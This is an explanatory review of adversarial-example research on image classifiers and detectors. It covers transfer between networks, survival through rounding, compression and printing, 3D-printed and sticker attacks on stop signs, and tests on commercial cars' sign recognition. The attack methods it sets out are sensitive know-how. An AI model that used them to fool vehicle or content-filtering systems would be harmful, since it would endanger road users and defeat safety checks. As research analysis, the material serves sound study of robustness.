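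At most 25 of these perturbations can be at right angles to one another, because the squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1 and each one here is at least 1/25. In general, if α is the smallest cosine that suffices, the limit is 1/α², rounded down. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this many directions exist if the image has enough pixels. Their printed formula for α is inverted, and they wrongly say that the number of directions falls as the budget grows. A larger budget lowers α, which allows more directions.

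They built such sets of directions for MNIST digits, using perturbations of length 5, or about 0.18 per pixel. Because the calculation is only approximate, they counted a direction only if it also fooled a real network.

| Source and target | Directions that fooled the source | Directions that also fooled the target | Random mixtures that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | 44.3 | 24.9 | 89% |
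| Two convolutional networks | 15.2 | 2.2 | 63% |

The counts are averages per digit. The random mixtures are perturbations of the same length drawn from the space that the directions span. So many of them work that the examples must fill a connected region rather than lie along a few isolated lines. The paper's summary reports a shared space of about 25 dimensions, but this figure applies only to the fully connected pair. Convolutional networks, which are closer to those used for photographs, shared about two of the directions found.

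Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost at right angles. The same geometry helps explain why adversarial examples can still transfer between them. A perturbation does not have to follow the target's gradient closely if it is long. With a length of 35 and a cosine of 0.1, it moves the image 3.5 along that gradient, while the early attacks on AlexNet needed a total length of only about 2.5 on average.

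Some perturbations transfer between networks even though they were made without attacking any network. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST and shifted every 3 and 7 along it, towards the other class, by a distance of 4. The digits stayed readable, though some showed a faint ghost of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. Any classifier that relies on the overall difference between the classes is vulnerable to this shift, however it was trained, but the convolutional network relied on that difference less than the other two did.

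A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on many images, so an attacker can prepare it before seeing the image to be altered. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported such patterns in 2016. According to Liu and colleagues, working independently at the same time, images altered with these patterns also fooled other ImageNet networks, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested only untargeted transfer.

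### Two accurate classifiers with different weaknesses

Two accurate classifiers can each be easy to fool even when the usual attacks do not transfer between them. Tramèr and colleagues built a task where this happens. They began with a linear and a quadratic classifier for telling 3s from 7s. The quadratic one can also use products of pairs of pixels. These initial classifiers were both over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of the adversarial examples transferred between them.

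They then marked two pixels, a and b, near the centre of every image, allowing them to take negative values. The pixels have the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3, so the product ab is positive for a 7 and negative for a 3.

A linear classifier cannot use this mark. Its score for the two pixels has the form ua + vb, which averages to zero over the two kinds of 7 (both pixels at +1 or both at −1) and also over the two kinds of 3. No choice of u and v can therefore separate the classes, so the classifier has to rely on the strokes of the digit. The quadratic classifier can use the product ab, which identifies every digit.

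To illustrate an attack with made-up numbers, let s be the evidence from the strokes, positive for a 7 and negative for a 3. The linear classifier's score is s, and the quadratic classifier's is s + 10ab. A positive score means "7". The example starts with a 7 for which s = 2 and a = b = 1.

| Change to the 7 | Linear score | Quadratic score | Classifiers fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 12 | Neither |
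| Strokes altered so that s = −2 | −2 | 8 | Linear |
| One centre pixel changed from 1 to −1 | 2 | −8 | Quadratic |
| Both changes together | −2 | −12 | Both |

Tramèr and colleagues found in their experiment that each classifier has a small perturbation that fools it but not the other. They describe the attack on the quadratic classifier as flipping the signs of the two centre pixels, but flipping both would leave the product of the pixels unchanged, so the attack must flip only one.

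The two classifiers have some adversarial examples in common, since combining the changes fools both. But the example shows that an attack on one vulnerable classifier doesn't automatically work on another. Transfer depends on the two classifiers having learned similar features. The task is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

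For several years researchers measured transfer mainly between convolutional networks. Yu and colleagues tested a wider range, including vision transformers, which apply self-attention to patches of an image. They used seven source networks to make adversarial examples from 5,000 ImageNet photographs, then tested them on 18 target networks. Their perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the common limit. The table gives fooling rates for some of the pairs.

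| Target | PGD on ResNet-50 | Best of nine attacks on ResNet-50 | PGD on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 49.0% | 92.9% | 11.4% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 40.9% | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 12.2% | 55.6% | 7.8% |
| ViT-S/16 (small transformer) | 3.8% | 21.6% | 57.6% |
| ViT-L/16 (large transformer) | 1.0% | 4.8% | 36.4% |
| Swin-B (transformer with a different layout) | 2.9% | 14.6% | 14.0% |

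PGD examples made for ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 about half the time and ViT-L/16 only 1% of the time. Some of that 1% may be ordinary mistakes, because Yu and colleagues chose photographs that all seven source networks classified correctly, and ViT-L/16 was not one of the seven. Similarity in architecture only roughly predicts transfer. Inception-v3 is convolutional like ResNet-50, but only 12% of ResNet-50's examples fooled it, and examples transferred far more between the two ViT networks than between either of them and Swin-B, another transformer.

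Transfer is also lopsided. PGD examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 10.2% of the time, while those made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 only 2.3% of the time. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also found that examples made on transformers generally transferred better than those made on older convolutional networks.

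Yu and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated transfer. In their hardest test, one example had to fool all 18 networks. PGD on ResNet-50 produced such examples for 0.1% of the 5,000 images, and the best combination of attack and source network did so for 5.56%, or 278 images. The claim in the paper's abstract that no single example transfers to all the networks is therefore too strong.

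Low rates like these may reflect a weak attack rather than a safe target, just as a failed white-box attack may be little evidence that a defence works. In Wang and colleagues' review, for example, the basic iterative attack on ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255, succeeded 7.5% of the time against a vision transformer. With the same source and budget, the review's best attack, OPS, succeeded 90.6% of the time against that transformer and at least 95% of the time against three others. Ordinary errors cannot explain the gap, because they would have helped the weak attack too.

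Plain PGD keeps fitting an image to the details of one network, including details that no other network shares. Most of the stronger attacks are designed to prevent this overfitting. Some average the gradient over many resized, shifted or otherwise altered copies of the image, and OPS also adds random perturbations. Others keep a running average of past gradients, called momentum, or change how the gradient passes back through the network.

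Liu and colleagues had earlier introduced attacking several networks at once to improve transfer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, examples made with a momentum attack on ResNet-50 fooled the vision transformer 14.5% of the time and a Swin transformer 28.1% of the time. When the examples were made on four convolutional networks together, the rates rose to 32.2% and 65.3%. A perturbation that fools several networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them.

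### Choosing the wrong label in advance

Targeted transfer is harder because the second network must make the same mistake as the first. Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples made on a single ImageNet network almost never made another network output the chosen label, even at perturbation sizes where untargeted examples usually transferred. When the attack used several source networks, a large share of the targeted examples transferred. In 2023 Yu and colleagues still measured targeted fooling rates close to zero for most networks and attacks.

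By 2026 this was no longer true of the best attacks. Wang and colleagues ran each targeted attack for 300 steps, compared with 10 for untargeted ones. L2T, which had the highest average success rate among attacks that transform the image, learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step. Examples it made using only ResNet-50 caused a vision transformer to output the chosen label for 41.5% of images and a Swin transformer to do so for 84.3%. With a thousand possible labels, a network would rarely output the chosen one by accident, so these figures are stronger evidence of transfer than an untargeted success rate of the same size.

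L2T succeeded less than 3% of the time against four of five defences, including adversarial training and randomised smoothing, but 86.8% of the time against the fifth, which removes noise from an image before classifying it. OPS did better than L2T against the other four, succeeding 45.2% of the time against the adversarially trained network, but it succeeded only 13.0% of the time against the undefended vision transformer.

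### Comparing attacks fairly

The reversal between OPS and L2T is not unusual. In Yu and colleagues' tests, examples made on ResNet-50 with LinBP, an attack that ignores some of the network's nonlinear steps when computing gradients, fooled VGG-16 91.5% of the time. The figure for SGM, which gives more weight to the connections that skip layers, was 85.4%. Against the small transformer ViT-S/16, SGM did better than LinBP, at 21.6% to 15.2%. An attack that averages over shifted images did better than plain PGD from ResNet-50 to transformers, but worse from one transformer to another. A claim that one attack transfers better than another therefore needs to specify the source and target networks.

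Many published improvements also rest on weak comparisons. VMI-FGSM, an attack that smooths the gradient using points around the image, had an average success rate of 52.7% in Wang and colleagues' tests. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it scored lower. Wang and colleagues blame papers that left out strong existing attacks or compared their method with attacks from a different category. The averages also overstate how well every method transfers, because they include success against ResNet-50, the source network.

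One of the review's own comparisons is doubtful. The review states that attacks designed for targeted transfer generally outperform adapted untargeted ones, and highlights a method that averaged 41.3%. But L2T, which it lists as untargeted, averaged 56.6% in the same table.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found that some papers allow their own method more knowledge than the older attacks they compare it with. When they gave one of these older attacks access to substitute networks as well, the newer method was no longer better. They also recommend giving every attack the same running time instead of the same number of steps, because a real attacker with limited time can run many more steps of a fast attack.

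Li and colleagues tested whether combining separate improvements to an attack makes it transfer better. They used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 5,000 photographs that all ten of their networks labelled correctly. Their best combination added noise, dropped patches of the perturbation, resized and shifted the image, and used momentum. Averaged over every choice of source network, it reduced the accuracy of the other networks to 42.4%. Adding two more published techniques slightly weakened the attack, although each had seemed to help when tested alone.

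They also found that many studies feed the altered image into the target without the resizing and cropping a working system would apply. With basic examples from ResNet-50, restoring these steps raised the targets' average accuracy from 86.2% to 87.8%, which removed about an eighth of the attacks' successes. Wang and colleagues add that some studies never save the altered image as an ordinary file, so an image file may not be able to store the values they tested. These corrections are small compared with the differences between attacks, but they all lower the measured transfer.

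### Shared training data

According to Li and colleagues, nearly all recent transfer attacks assume that the attacker either can train on the target's data or has another network trained on the same dataset, and their own benchmark does too. High rates between ImageNet networks therefore do not show how often an attack would work on a company's system trained on private pictures. In the digit experiments, attacks transferred substantially between networks trained on separate samples, but those samples came from one collection and had the same ten labels. The main exception among these tests is Clarifai, a single service tested in 2016.

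Developers often train vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together, to give a picture and its caption similar internal representations. Wang and colleagues attribute transfer between such models to this shared arrangement of pictures and words, and describe an attack that alters both the picture and the text to make their representations less similar. The review gives no success rates for these models, so this explanation remains less well tested than the results for image classifiers.

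## Do adversarial examples survive rounding, compression, printing and a moving camera?

Even an attacker with full access to a network can fail, because the network may never receive the exact numbers the attack computed. Saving an image rounds its pixel values, compression discards fine detail, and a camera adds blur, noise and a new viewing angle. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that earlier attacks on neural networks had fed the altered image straight into the network.

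The smallest successful perturbation ends just past the decision boundary, so anything that weakens it can push the image back across. Suppose a network changes its answer when a perturbation in some direction reaches a length of 1, and a slight blur shortens any perturbation by a fifth. The blur would shrink a perturbation of 1.05 to 0.84, restoring the correct label, but would shrink one of 1.5 only to 1.2, which still fools the network. Real transformations also alter the photograph itself, so this arithmetic is only approximate, but larger perturbations survived better in most experiments.

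### Rounding to whole brightness steps

Attack programs usually compute pixel values as decimals, while an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, looked at 25 conference papers from 2019 on adversarial attacks and found that in 88% of them, the attacks produced values that such a file could not store.

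Rounding can erase a perturbation completely. If FGSM moves every value by 0.4 of a brightness step, rounding restores the original photograph, but if it moves every value by 0.6, rounding enlarges the change to a full step. Other attacks change some values more than others, so rounding may remove only part of the perturbation. Bonnet and colleagues calculated that rounding shrinks a perturbation in a random direction if its root-mean-square size is below about 0.28 of a step. At 0.2, only about one value in 80 changes by at least the half step needed to survive rounding.

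The 2013 perturbations for AlexNet averaged 1.7 steps, well above this threshold. But Cubuk and colleagues showed how small a change can cause a failure by using an attack of 0.2 of a step per value, and saving the picture would erase a change that small. The network still gives wrong answers on those unrounded inputs, though nobody could submit them by uploading an ordinary image file.

A large perturbation can be fragile too if the attack has made it no larger than needed to fool the network. Bonnet and colleagues fooled an adversarially trained network by altering a photograph of a street sign by about 7 brightness steps per value. Rounding changed each value by at most half a step, yet it restored the correct label.

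An attacker can keep rounding from weakening an adversarial example by choosing which way to round each value. Bonnet and colleagues used the gradient to estimate how rounding up or down would affect the prediction, and ranked the choices by how much each helped the attack relative to the distortion it added. They then searched for the smallest set of choices that fooled the network, which took at most 18 extra passes through it. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and an undefended network, this method kept the success rates of four attacks close to their levels before rounding.

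Carlini and Wagner had already allowed for rounding in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They noted that rounding rarely affects FGSM when each pixel value changes by a tenth of the full range, but that it matters for much smaller perturbations like their own. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if the rounded image still fooled the network. Rounding is a good reason to distrust very small reported perturbations, but it gives little protection against an attacker who plans for it.

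### Compression and cropping

JPEG compression also rounds, but more coarsely. It splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) applied JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75 to images made with FGSM to fool the ImageNet network OverFeat. OverFeat labelled 58% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

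| Change to each value, in brightness steps | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after compression | Share of the lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

JPEG compression undid most of the damage at one step but little of it at ten, although even the largest changes were barely visible. To test whether any disturbance of the same strength would help, Dziugaite and colleagues took the changes that JPEG had made to each image in the one-step test, shuffled them among the pixels, and added them to the altered image. Accuracy fell to 7%, from 23% on the altered images alone. The recovery must therefore depend on which changes JPEG makes, but they wrote that they did not yet understand why compression works.

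Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, imitated the flaws of a scanner. They used 10,000 FGSM digits, each perturbed only until the network misread it. After they trimmed each 28-pixel image to 27 pixels and stretched it back, the network read 78% correctly. Shifting the digit by one pixel restored 65%, blurring restored 59% and random noise restored 28%. Combining the predictions for five crops restored 91%, and turning every pixel black or white restored 99%.

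Graese and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that, for reading text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". Every digit they tested carried the smallest FGSM perturbation that worked, which is the kind most likely to fail. Converting the image to black and white is also unusually effective on MNIST, because most pixels are already close to black or white and a threshold near the middle removes any modest change. The same conversion removes most of the content of a photograph. When the team applied a mixture of shifting, noise, blurring and cropping to 15,000 adversarially altered ImageNet photographs, GoogLeNet labelled 63% correctly.

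They also estimated the risk for a car that photographs a sign 30 times in one second. Assuming the network gets each frame right 90% of the time, independently of the others, they put the chance of 15 wrong frames at about one in a million. Their formula gives about one in six million, but the independence assumption is a bigger problem because every frame shows the same altered sign. If one frame fools the network, the next one probably will too.

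### Printing and photographing

Kurakin and colleagues printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. Codes in the corners of each sheet let a program straighten and crop the pictures. They tested Inception-v3 on 102 randomly chosen photographs for each attack and budget. The table gives the destruction rates, the share of adversarial examples that the network classified correctly after they were printed and photographed.

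| Budget | One step (FGSM) | Repeated steps | Repeated steps towards the least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8/255 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4/255 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2/255 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

Each figure comes from fewer than 102 images and could easily be off by ten percentage points, but the main patterns are clear. Larger perturbations mostly survived better, and those from FGSM, the crudest attack, survived best. FGSM changes nearly every value by the full budget, while the repeated-step attacks find finer patterns that work better on the original file but worse on a photograph of a print.

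The destruction rate doesn't account for mistakes caused by printing itself, so it helps to compare photographs of altered and unaltered prints. With FGSM at 16/255, the network labelled 36.4% of the altered prints correctly and 79.8% of the unaltered ones, a large effect. With the least-likely-label attack at 4/255, the figures were 75.8% and 76.8%. That attack had cut accuracy to 9.8% on the original files, but almost none of its effect remained after the images were printed and photographed.

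In a second test, Kurakin and colleagues kept only adversarial images that the network got wrong with at least 80% confidence. This lowered the destruction rate at 16/255 to 5.1% for FGSM but raised it to 60.0% for the repeated-step attack. They suggest that the repeated-step attack often reaches high confidence through fine adjustments that a camera cannot reproduce.

In separate tests on digital images, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the examples from FGSM and the basic repeated-step attack. Blur, noise and JPEG compression were much more damaging, destroying up to 80% or 90% of the examples from the repeated-step attacks. None of the attacks was designed to withstand these transformations, so an attacker who planned for them could probably do better.

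### The stop-sign dispute

A driver approaching a stop sign sees it from a changing distance and angle, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had held the camera straight in front of the page. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested whether distance would defeat the attack on YOLO, a detector, which has to find the objects in a scene as well as label them.

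In one experiment, researchers altered 100 cropped photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The small prints stood in for full-size signs a few metres away. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered by a repeated-step attack. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. The destruction rate, which is the share of adversarial images that stop fooling the detector after being printed and photographed, rose from 32% at the shorter distance to 86% at the longer one.

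This only weakly supported the title, because YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, leaving few detections for the attack to prevent. An attack could also work better from farther away. For 30 other signs, Lu and colleagues used FGSM to make coarser patterns against a separate traffic-sign classifier. Those patterns reduced YOLO's detections from 20 signs to 14 at 0.5 metres, and from 9 to 2 at 1.5 metres. All the attacks they tried were also designed for a single fixed image, and they left open whether someone could build an example that works from most viewpoints.

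About a week later, OpenAI published a reply, *Robust adversarial inputs*, in which Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging one altered picture by just 0.2% made the network classify it as a tabby cat again instead of a desktop computer. But an attack that accounted for many sizes and angles produced a picture that fooled the network at all of them. This answered the general question of whether one picture could fool a network from many viewpoints, though only for a classifier and a digital picture of a cat.

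Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, described the method in full and called it expectation over transformation. Instead of making one image fool the network, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

E[log P(t | T(x′))] − λ · E[d(T(x′), T(x))]

Here T is a random transformation, such as a rotation followed by a change of brightness, and E is the average over all the transformations the attacker has chosen. P is the probability that the network gives to the target label t. The distance d measures how different the altered and original pictures look after the same transformation, and λ sets how heavily the attacker penalises visible changes. The search repeats four steps:

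1. Draw a set of random transformations.
2. Apply each one to the current altered image and run the network on the results.
3. Compute the gradient of the formula back through each transformation to the image, and average the gradients.
4. Change the image slightly in that direction.

Averaging helps an attack work at different distances. Suppose pattern A raises the score for "rifle" by 3 when the camera is close but lowers it by 2 from further away, while pattern B raises it by 1 at both distances. An ordinary attack on the close-up chooses A, but an attack that averages the effect over both distances chooses B, because B's average is 1 and A's is 0.5.

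Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs to make Inception-v3 give each one a randomly chosen wrong label. They then tested each altered image under 1,000 new random combinations of scaling, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, shifting, noise and brightness changes. On average, the model gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time and the correct one 0.9% of the time.

They then treated the rendering of a three-dimensional object as one more transformation, which let the attack change the colours on the object's surface. They 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with these patterns and took 100 photographs of each while moving around them. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31, and labelled it correctly in 10. It labelled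 unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

Athalye and colleagues found that robustness to a wider range of transformations, such as changes in viewpoint, generally requires a larger perturbation, and some of their perturbations were noticeable. The method does not guarantee robustness to conditions outside the chosen range. However, the network misclassified the turtle in very different lighting, even though the simulation of lighting and printing was crude.

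Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked full-size stop signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They designed the perturbation using simulated changes and real photographs of signs from many distances and angles, restricted it to patches shaped like graffiti, and added a penalty for colours that a printer could not reproduce. When they put black and white stickers on a real sign, a sign classifier gave the chosen wrong label, such as "Speed Limit 45", in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Graese and colleagues had assumed that a classifier would label 90% of frames correctly and that its errors would be independent from frame to frame.

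Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) responded in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos of these altered signs. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

Lu and colleagues argued that the sign classifier was easier to attack than a detector. Its input was cropped closely around the sign and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign and rarely does so exactly, so the pattern appears in a slightly different position each time. Its input also includes more pixels and some of the background.

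These are good reasons to expect detectors to be harder to fool, but the experiment used stickers designed for another network. It showed only that those stickers did not transfer. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical example that fooled a detector.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) attacked a newer version of YOLO, which divides a picture into 361 cells and considers five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. Their attack found the box with the highest probability of containing a stop sign and lowered that probability until it fell below the threshold for reporting a sign. During this process, they also varied the sign's size, position and perspective.

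| Attack | Detector | Frames fooled indoors | Frames fooled outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers on the sign | YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| The same poster | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

Eykholt and colleagues designed the poster to fool YOLO, so the last row shows transfer to a detector they had not designed it for. The attacks worked at up to 30 feet (9 metres). The researchers left tests on moving vehicles and real self-driving cars to later work.

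Changes of distance and angle therefore protect a detector only from attacks that don't account for them. The successful sign attacks used clearly visible stickers and posters. These didn't change the sign's correct label, but they exceeded the usual limits on how far a pixel may change, so they are poor evidence that a faint perturbation would work on a road.

### Tests on commercial cars

Carmakers do not publish the networks in their cars, so these systems are harder to study than academic detectors. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both.

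They rebuilt three published attacks meant to hide a sign from a detector, including the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues. They made each attack on two public detectors, which gave 30 combinations of attack, source detector, car and sign. For each combination they drove towards the sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park in bright sunshine. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

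The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, it worked all three times. One of these used the sticker method made on Faster R-CNN, which had fooled other academic detectors only 18.9% of the time in its original tests. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the transfer tests of the original papers.

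Three runs are too few to show how reliable any one combination is. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. But the other 28 combinations failed in all 84 runs, so it is very unlikely that these attacks work often on such cars. The attackers knew nothing about the cars' networks, and an attack designed for a particular car might do much better. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

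They also found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory after it is out of view. They showed a parked car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. With such a car, a single detection is enough to make a false sign work or to defeat an attack that hides a real one.

An attack's average success rate over video frames can differ greatly from its success rate over a car's whole approach to a sign. Suppose the car gets ten independent chances to recognise a sign, and stickers hide it 90% of the time at each one. The sign would stay hidden throughout in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of approaches. A false sign that fools the car only 10% of the time at each chance would succeed at least once in about 65% of approaches. Real chances are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. When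 Wang and colleagues accounted for the car's memory of signs it had already detected, some hiding attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

Memory cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because the one car that did not remember signs resisted every attack, and the car that failed to detect stop signs under attack did remember signs. At least for the first car, the likelier explanation is that patterns made on public detectors did not transfer to its network.

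### A striped pattern that changes distance

More recent work has targeted distance estimates rather than labels. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) described tests on stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two pictures taken side by side. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system behind it underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking.

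A stereo system finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

Z = f · b / s

where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the gap between the cameras and s is the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and cameras 0.12 metres apart, a shift of 12 pixels means 10 metres. If stripes repeat every 4 pixels, the system may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 16, which gives 7.5 metres.

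The weakness affected conventional algorithms as well as AI models, and ordinary objects such as a striped fence can trigger it without an attacker. It is a real physical failure but not an adversarial example as defined here, because the pattern is plainly visible, the error is in distance rather than a label, and the cause lies partly in how stereo vision works. The University of Florida announcement gives no success rates, so the result can't be compared with those for road signs.

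### Do small-perturbation tests match real attackers?

A limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value fits an attacker who can set every pixel and needs the picture to look unchanged to someone who knows the original. Few attackers are in that position, because most don't need the result to resemble a particular original. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or take it down, and the main advantage of stickers is that passers-by may mistake them for graffiti. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past an automatic filter can crop it, add a border or use a different picture.

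The obstacles an attacker realistically faces also depend on how the image reaches the network. Graese and colleagues acknowledge that cameras and scanners offer no protection when the attacker submits the file directly, for example to get past an image filter. Bonnet and colleagues describe an attacker who knows a social network's classifier perfectly but must upload a picture in a format the site accepts. That attacker faces rounding and perhaps compression, but no change of angle. Eykholt and colleagues instead assume an attacker who can alter a road sign but has no control over the car's camera or software.

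The success rates of the physical attacks described here show what a skilled person could do with time, a printer and, in most cases, full access to the target network or a good substitute for it. They don't measure how often criminals use such methods, because researchers carried out all of the attacks.

This makes small-perturbation tests less useful for predicting crime, but no less useful for measuring how badly a network can fail in the worst case, which is another purpose Carlini and colleagues gave for them. The same kind of search also made the physical attacks possible, since the turtle and the stickers were made by adding changes of viewpoint to digital attacks.

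## Does the linear behaviour of networks explain them?

A single FGSM step often fools a network, and images made this way survive printing better than those from more refined attacks. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a crude method works because deep networks are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suspected that adversarial examples came from the networks' extreme nonlinearity, which could leave small pockets of wrong answers around every image.

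### How small changes add up

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Its score is w·x, where w is the list of weights, and the sign of the score decides the label. A perturbation r changes the score to

w·(x + r) = w·x + w·r

If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every pixel the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Then r = ε·sign(w), every term in w·r is positive, and the score rises by

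ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If ε is 0.25 and all the weights have the same size m, the attack shifts the score by 0.25 × m × 784, or 196m. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.25 × m × √784, or 7m. The attack changes each pixel by the same amount as the noise but has 28 times the effect. This ratio is √n for an image with n input values, so for a 224×224 colour photograph, which has three values per pixel, it would be about 388.

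Digital cameras discard differences smaller than one brightness step, so a classifier should ignore them too. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear classifier can't do this reliably, because many tiny changes with the same signs as its weights add up to a large change in its output.

Deep networks are not linear overall, but engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because this makes the networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack that is exact for linear classifiers to damage deep networks as well. FGSM applies that attack to a deep network by using the network's gradient in place of the weight vector w.

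### Tests on digits and photographs

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on several MNIST classifiers at ε = 0.25. The softmax classifier computes a linear score for each digit. The maxout network is deep, and each of its units outputs the largest of several linear functions. By contrast, each score in the RBF (radial basis function) network falls as an image gets further from a stored pattern.

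| Classifier | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Average of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% | not given |
| Network that also models what digits look like | 97.5% | not given |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Averaging twelve networks hardly helped, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks.

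A perturbation of 0.25 is easy to see and about eight times the common limit of 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this size on the grounds that each MNIST pixel essentially represents "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits. The correct labels therefore stay the same, but the results provide little evidence about changes too small to notice.

Photographs are a better test of small changes. Changing each pixel value in the well-known panda picture by only about one brightness step fooled GoogLeNet, though this is a single example. In the compression tests by Dziugaite and colleagues, FGSM steps of the same size more than halved OverFeat's accuracy, so one straight step can greatly reduce accuracy even when it is nearly invisible.

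Goodfellow and colleagues also moved a handwritten 4 back and forth along its FGSM direction. The maxout network's ten scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong labels persisted over wide, continuous ranges of ε. If adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets, the wrong labels would have appeared only at scattered points. The test covered a single digit, but its result fits the later finding that adversarial images usually keep their wrong label with added random noise.

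Linearity might also explain why different classifiers often make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. They made adversarial examples for a maxout network and looked at those that also fooled a second classifier. A softmax classifier gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, while an RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

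Random choice among nine wrong digits would give 11% agreement, but this baseline is too low because some digits look alike and a network's errors can concentrate on a few labels. In another test, for example, a maxout network gave the label 5 to 45% of the random-noise images that fooled it. The gap of 30 percentage points between the softmax and RBF classifiers is therefore more informative than either figure alone. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity does not explain all the shared mistakes.

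The RBF network is a partial test of what happens without linearity. It was much less confident when fooled, but it still misread more than half of the altered digits, and a stronger attack might have fooled it more often. Its confidence was low on unaltered digits too, averaging only 60.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper networks with enough nonlinearity to resist the attack, but these made many errors even on their training data. They concluded that easily trained networks are also easy to fool.

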